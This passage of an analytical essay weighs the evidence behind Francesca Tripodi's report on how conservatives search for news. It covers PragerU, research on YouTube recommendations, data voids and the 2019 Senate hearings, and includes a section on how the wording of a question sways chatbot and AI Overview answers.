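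The studies also measured different outcomes, with Trielli and Diakopoulos looking at which sources Google returned and Leung and Urminsky at what people believed afterwards. A modest difference in search results could matter to readers like Silas, who may stop at the first thing they see. But Tripodi concludes that searching for exact quotes "ends up reaffirming" conservatives' positions, which would be generally true only if much of what they type consisted of slanted or distinctive phrases. She did not record her interviewees' searches, so she cannot say how often they typed such phrases.

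### Whether wording also steers AI answers

Many people now ask a chatbot, or read the AI Overview that Google often puts above its links. This could make the wording of a query matter less, because a chatbot can point out that a question rests on a false assumption. In an early study, Leung and Urminsky showed 774 people an answer from ChatGPT 3.5 to one of two opposite queries. The answers acknowledged the other side, but people's beliefs still differed in the direction of the query, by about half a standard deviation for petrol prices, crime and nuclear energy. Google's results had produced a much larger effect for nuclear energy, a similar one for petrol prices and a smaller one for crime.

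ChatGPT 3.5 is now long out of date. In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) tested Google's AI answers in April 2025 with questions about pregnancy and baby care. They worded each question three ways, asking for example whether infants can have juice, whether juice is safe for them and whether it is unsafe. For 118 questions, all three versions produced an AI Overview, and the slant of the answer did not vary significantly with the slant of the question (p = 0.08). This is weak evidence of no effect, because p was close to the usual threshold of 0.05. The test also didn't account for the three versions being matched, and doing so would have made a small effect easier to detect. Medical questions also often have an agreed answer, which political ones may lack.

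*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) reports a clearer effect in AI systems that answer health questions from documents they are given. Answers were most often correct when the question assumed something true, less often when it was neutral, and least often when it assumed something false. This order held for every model and dataset tested. Misleading questions often led to wrong answers even when the documents were helpful, so good sources alone do not fully solve the problem.

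OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes the company's own test for political bias. According to The Decoder, the test used around 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from liberal to conservative. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) quotes the company's finding that its models stay "near-objective" on neutral or slightly slanted prompts but show moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. Although OpenAI tested its own product by its own definition of bias, the pattern resembles the one for search, where loaded queries have more effect than ordinary ones.

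Models also differ a lot in how much wording sways them. *SWAY* (2026) measures how much more a model agrees with a position when the wording nudges it towards that position than when it nudges it away. Most scores for the six models were positive. On moral judgements, Mistral averaged 0.52 and Claude Sonnet 0.13. On debate questions, Claude Haiku's score was slightly negative.

In *FramingQA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) kept the facts of legal, medical and financial cases fixed and varied the question. They tested nine open models, all small compared with the leading ones. Models with good average accuracy almost never answered every version of a case correctly. That is a demanding standard, because each case had more than fifty yes-or-no versions. If its errors were independent, a model that got each version right 95% of the time would get every version right in only about 6% of cases.

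Designers can reduce the effect of wording. Leung and Urminsky had 793 people ask a chatbot about age and mental ability. The researchers instructed one version to give the most relevant answer and another to cover several perspectives. People who used the broader version ended up with a more positive view of ageing and found its answers just as useful. In a similar experiment with a search engine, people rated broader results as highly as those from their own searches. But Leung and Urminsky did not check whether the new beliefs were more accurate. On a question with a clear answer, such as whether NFL ratings fell in 2017, giving both sides equal space would mislead people.

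## Search as a means of political influence, and how the report was received

In the last part of her report, Tripodi turns from people who search to conservative media producers who want their content to be found. She argues that these producers supply the facts and documents that practitioners of scriptural inference look for, and that they use search engine optimisation, which means writing and tagging content so that it ranks high for chosen queries. She adds that they bring mainstream conservatives close to the far right through shared guests and YouTube's recommendations. Her main example is PragerU.

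### PragerU and its audience

The talk-show host Dennis Prager co-founded Prager University (PragerU) in 2009. It awards no degrees and is best known for five-minute videos in which a presenter makes a conservative case about politics, history or religion. PragerU counted over 650 million views in 2017. According to Tripodi, everyone in her study had liked or shared its videos on Facebook or used language from them in front of her. Delilah, the student who took Russian interference seriously, loved them because she could watch them between classes. At one monthly meeting, a Republican spokeswoman recommended them as protection against "institutional indoctrination" in schools and universities.

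The videos suit people who want to see the evidence for themselves. In one, the lawyer Tara Ross uses the Constitution to defend the Electoral College. In another, the commentator Ben Shapiro says that patriarchy is not real, partly because young, single women without children earn more than their male counterparts. Tripodi grants that the figure may be true, but replies that having children reduces women's earnings and not men's. In a third, the professor Carol Swain recounts that the Democratic Party fought against the abolition of slavery and founded the Ku Klux Klan, but she does not explain how much both parties have changed since.

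Tripodi concludes that, in general, PragerU's facts "do not lie" but PragerU leaves out the evidence against its claims. This is her best criticism of PragerU, and it also shows a weakness in scriptural inference. Someone who checked Shapiro's figure against its source might find it accurate and still be misled, because that check would not reveal what he had left out.

In March 2018 BuzzFeed published a critical article about how PragerU wins converts. Five days later, Tripodi reports, PragerU emailed its subscribers an excerpt that called PragerU one of the "most influential forces in online media". The email didn't mention that the article was critical, which subscribers could have learned by reading the original.

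Tripodi concludes that PragerU's messaging "is working", because by the end of her study she could no longer tell its positions from those of her interviewees. That doesn't show that PragerU persuaded them. They may have watched its videos because they already agreed, or picked up the same arguments from Fox News and talk radio. Demand seems to have mattered a lot, since the Electoral College video became popular only after Trump had won the presidency while losing the popular vote, though it had come out earlier. To tell whether PragerU changed her interviewees' views, Tripodi would have needed to know what they thought before they found it, or to show the videos to some people and not others.

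The same problem affects Tripodi's most worrying example, in which Pastor Tom and Sarah both told her that the billionaire George Soros was paying for protests. She connects this claim to old antisemitic stories about rich Jews causing social disorder, and notes that both trusted PragerU. But she does not cite a PragerU video that makes the claim, and both also followed Fox News and The Daily Signal, the Heritage Foundation's news site. She shows that the theory had reached respected members of local Republican groups, but not how it reached them.

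### Guests and the far right

Much of Tripodi's case about the far right concerns which hosts and guests appear together. Dave Rubin, a YouTube host who used to call himself a progressive, presented PragerU's video "Why I Left the Left". In November 2017 he interviewed Stefan Molyneux, who claimed during the interview that black people have smaller brains. A PragerU viewer who likes Rubin and looks up his other work can therefore reach "race science" in two steps. Tripodi also draws on work by Rebecca Lewis, then at Data & Society, who was mapping the connections among such hosts and guests.

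A shared guest does not establish endorsement, and a guest's guest is even weaker evidence of it. In a PragerU video, the podcaster Michael Knowles distances conservatives from the "alt-right", a loose white nationalist movement, though he also claims it has more in common with the left. PragerU's founder listed three former prime ministers and four Pulitzer Prize winners among his presenters in *Statement by Dennis Prager to Senate Committee* (Prager, 2019), and PragerU's viewers are as close to those presenters as they are to the host who had Molyneux as a guest.

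Even so, an interview can introduce people to an idea without endorsing it. Much depends on whether the host challenges the guest, and Tripodi does not describe how Rubin responded.

Tripodi gives no example of an interviewee who went from PragerU to a white nationalist channel. The students in her focus group said that "white supremacy and Nazism should never be tolerated", and she says that Sarah and Pastor Tom did not visit sites like Infowars. The clearest exposure to such content that she records was on her own project account, where Facebook showed her an advertisement for T-shirts with the slogan "It's OKAY To Be White", a phrase from a campaign that began on the message board 4chan.

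### Does YouTube lead people there?

When Tripodi was writing, many researchers suspected that YouTube's recommendations led people towards extremes. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci had watched videos of Trump rallies and found that YouTube then autoplayed white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. In spring 2018, Jonas Kaiser and Adrian Rauchfleisch mapped which channels YouTube recommended alongside one another, and found conservative and far-right channels close together on the map. Such a map doesn't measure how many people follow the recommendations.

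Early reviews of the research supported the suspicion. *Systematic review* found seven studies of whether the recommender helped people reach extremist content, and six of them implicated it. In one of the seven, 9.2% of participants had watched a video from an extremist channel, and 22.1% had watched one from the network that Lewis described, but these percentages do not show whether recommendations led people to the videos. Ledwich and Zaitsev, however, examined about 800 political channels and found that YouTube favoured mainstream and politically neutral ones, according to *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024).

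In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon and colleagues had automated accounts follow chains of recommendations. YouTube gave the "very right" and "very left" accounts plenty of one-sided videos from the start, but the videos hardly became more extreme along the chain. On a scale from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right), the average score moved from 0.77 to 0.79 for the "very right" accounts and from −0.75 to −0.79 for the "very left" accounts.

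That still leaves open what the same people would have watched without recommendations. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They took the viewing histories of 125 people, 93 of whom watched far-right channels. For each person, four bots watched the same 60 videos from that person's history, so that YouTube would learn the same tastes from all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the history, while the other three picked from YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule, such as always taking the top one.

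The bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan on average than those watched by the bot that copied the person, and the difference was largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right suggestions almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos but lasted longer on the homepage.

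Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that what people watch mostly reflects their own preferences, but earlier recommendations may have helped form those preferences. A person who found a far-right channel through a YouTube recommendation and then kept returning to it would count in this experiment as someone whose own choices were more extreme than the recommendations.

Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, studied who watches such channels. They combined a 2020 survey of 1,181 Americans with records of what they did online. A small group with high levels of racial and gender resentment did most of the watching, often as subscribers or after following links from other sites. Nyhan warned that this does not clear YouTube of responsibility. In Newswise's *Subscriptions Fuel Extreme YouTube Video Views*, he said the company was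 hosting the videos for free and "funneling" them to subscribers.

Experiments on opinions have also found little effect. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built a copy of YouTube and ran four experiments on gun control and the minimum wage with 8,883 people. In the main design, people chose up to five videos. Some saw balanced recommendations, while others saw recommendations in which three out of four videos took the same side as the one they had just watched. The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. The sessions lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, so the experiments provide little evidence about the effects of years of viewing, and they could have missed effects on a few susceptible people.

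These results do not refute what Tripodi wrote about 2017, because YouTube changed its recommender substantially in 2019 and most of the viewing data come from after that. The older evidence is mixed. Liu and colleagues describe a study of 349 channels by Ribeiro and others, which found that people who commented on moderately radical channels were more likely to comment on "alt-right" ones later, but found no direct recommendations from mainstream media to "alt-right" channels. These findings fit Tripodi's concern about hosts like Rubin better than her suggestion that conservatives in general were at risk.

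The later findings also suggest that Tripodi overstated the algorithm's role relative to that of the guests. If people reach extreme channels by subscribing and following links, a host they trust can introduce them to one through a guest, even if YouTube never recommends it.

### Reception in the press

Nieman Lab and the *Columbia Journalism Review*, whose readers are largely journalists, a group Tripodi's interviewees distrusted, both covered the report in 2018. Nieman Lab focused on how habits from Bible study carried over to Google, and on how searching could make people more certain of what they already believed. The *Review* focused more on how religious conservatives compare news coverage with a politician's exact words, and on Tripodi's view that they were already media literate.

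Published replies from conservative or evangelical writers are hard to find. The closest thing to a debate came after Tripodi testified in the US Senate. The socially conservative site MercatorNet published the psychologist Robert Epstein's testimony and announced that it would publish hers the next day as the opposing case.

### The first Senate hearing and data voids

Tripodi testified twice in 2019 to a Senate subcommittee on the Constitution chaired by Ted Cruz, whom she had used in the report as an example of the conservatism she was describing. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Stifling Free Speech* (2019) lists the witnesses on 10 April, including executives from Twitter and Facebook, a director of the anti-abortion film *Unplanned* and an officer of the anti-abortion group Susan B. Anthony List. Reason reported that Cruz focused on the treatment of anti-abortion views, while the senior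 Democrat, Mazie Hirono, wanted the subcommittee to look at hate speech and voter suppression instead.

Tripodi argued that people were mistaking the effects of their own queries for censorship. In her written testimony, published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, she said that searching for "conservative censorship" returned mostly conservative pages confirming that the threat was real, which would be unlikely if a company were trying to silence conservatives. She added that PragerU tagged as many of its YouTube videos "democrat" as "republican", and that its video attacking the idea of social justice was the top YouTube result for "social justice".

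She also told the senators about data voids, which are queries for which so little content exists that whoever publishes on them first can dominate the results. Her first example was "crisis actor", a term that conspiracy theorists use for people they accuse of pretending to be victims of mass shootings. Because hardly anyone else was writing about the phrase, people who searched for it found the conspiracy theorists' pages. Another witness, Robbie Parker, had lost his daughter in the Sandy Hook school shooting, and conspiracy theorists had accused him of acting.

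Her second example was Nellie Ohr, who had worked for Fusion GPS, the firm behind a dossier on Trump and Russia, and whose husband was a senior Justice Department official. Tripodi told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the first seven results for Ohr's name all came from conservative sources. Unlike the claims about "crisis actors", the facts about Ohr's job and marriage were real and arguably newsworthy. We can't tell by counting sources whether one-sided results reflect a story that partisans invented or one that other outlets neglected.

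Tripodi's report called the results of her search about Northam and $1.4 million "Republican-leaning", but in April 2019 she told the Senate that the same results were "exclusively conservative". She gave the senators more detail, listing opinion pieces by the Republican Governors Association and a conservative politician, a link to the group that paid for the advertisement, and a forum with a racist conspiracy theory. That list supports a strong conservative lean, but it doesn't show that every result was conservative.

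The NFL example also changed. In the report, searching for "NFL ratings up" returned headlines about fans who still supported the league. By July, Tripodi was telling the Senate Judiciary Committee that the search returned headlines about ratings being up, which would have made the contrast much sharper.

### Epstein, Prager and the second hearing

The second hearing, on 16 July, was about Google. Tripodi appeared on the same panel as Prager and Epstein, after Google vice president Karan Bhatia, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Google and Censorship through Search Engines* (2019). According to The Washington Times (2019), Cruz said that Google handled almost 90% of American searches and that 88 of its executives had donated to Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign. Hirono compared the hearing to "Groundhog Day".

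Epstein argued that Google could change elections without anyone noticing. In experiments he had published with Ronald Robertson, undecided people who saw search results favouring one candidate tended to move towards that candidate. He also had people record Google's results before the 2016 election, judged that these favoured Clinton, and estimated that they had won her at least 2.6 million votes. In *Why Google poses a serious threat to democracy*, he called for permanent systems to monitor what Google shows people.

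Tripodi testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee that Epstein had made "a methodological error" by choosing the queries in advance, since people with different politics search for different things. The objection is only partly right. An experiment on whether the order of results can change minds should keep the query fixed, because otherwise the experimenter cannot separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of the query's wording. Tripodi had also chosen the queries for her own demonstrations.

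Her objection is much stronger against the estimate of 2.6 million votes. That estimate depends on what real voters typed and saw, and on whether an effect from a short experiment lasts through a campaign in which people hear about the candidates from many other sources.

Showing that wording matters does not rule out bias in the ranking, because Google could respond to every change in a query and still favour liberal sources. *The Economist* ran a better test, which examined the ranking itself and which Bhatia (2019) described to the senators in *Testimony of Karan Bhatia*. The magazine used each news site's output, reach and accuracy to predict how often it should appear, then compared the predictions with 175,000 links that Google had returned for 31 search terms during 2018. It found no evidence of political bias, though someone who rejects its measure of accuracy could still reject the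 result.

Tripodi's newest evidence concerned Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, the Democratic representative known as AOC. On 9 July, Google's top stories for "AOC" came from Fox News and the *New York Post*. Tripodi told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Fox News was 6.7 times more likely than MSNBC to tag its YouTube videos with "AOC", and that this was "not accidental". But Fox may simply have made more videos about her, in which case the tag was accurate. YouTube tags also don't explain why Google chose particular news articles. The figure shows that Fox was more likely to be found under a Democrat's nickname, which counts against the idea that conservatives were invisible, but it is weak evidence that Fox was manipulating search results.

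Prager objected that YouTube had restricted 56 of PragerU's 320 five-minute videos, including one about the Ten Commandments. The restriction hid them from schools, libraries and families that used YouTube's filter for mature content. He said that Google had never explained why it restricted them, and that the reason was obviously the videos' conservative perspective.

Reason (2019) responded with Google figures showing that the filter blocked 71% of videos from The Young Turks, a left-wing channel, and a larger share of videos from Vox and the Huffington Post than from PragerU. These figures make a simple anti-conservative rule unlikely, but they do not show that YouTube treated every PragerU video properly, because a channel that covers more violent news should have more videos blocked. A fair comparison would need videos on the same subjects from both sides.

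Tripodi was too quick to dismiss this complaint. She told the Senate Judiciary Committee that if YouTube had removed conservative content or stopped paying for it, this was because the content broke the company's terms of service. At the same hearing, Bhatia admitted that Google's moderation systems sometimes make mistakes. Tripodi also argued that content people can easily find "is not being suppressed", but a platform can reduce a video's audience without deleting it.

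PragerU had already sued Google, and on 26 February 2020 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case. The judges held that the First Amendment restrains the government and that YouTube does not become part of the government by hosting public debate, according to FindLaw's *Prager University v. Google LLC*. They also rejected a claim of false advertising, partly because YouTube's statements about valuing free speech were too vague. Only 1.5% to 2% of users had the filter on. PragerU lost a separate case under California law in December 2022. A state appeals court found that Google had immunity as a publisher, according to Mealey's *Panel Rejects Conservative Group's 1st Amendment, UCL Suit Against Google* (2022). Neither ruling decided whether YouTube had judged PragerU's videos by their politics.

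### Tripodi's book

Tripodi developed the argument in *The Propagandists' Playbook* (Yale University Press, 2022). The report focuses mostly on voters who search in good faith and misunderstand the results. The book's subtitle, *How Conservative Elites Manipulate Search and Threaten Democracy*, emphasizes the people who supply the search phrases.

This makes the theory easier to test, since a researcher can search for the phrases without knowing what any voter believes. De León and colleagues searched for election-fraud slogans, but only after these had become famous. A stronger test of the book's argument would track a new phrase from its first use by a politician or broadcaster and record what people found when they searched for it before anyone had replied.
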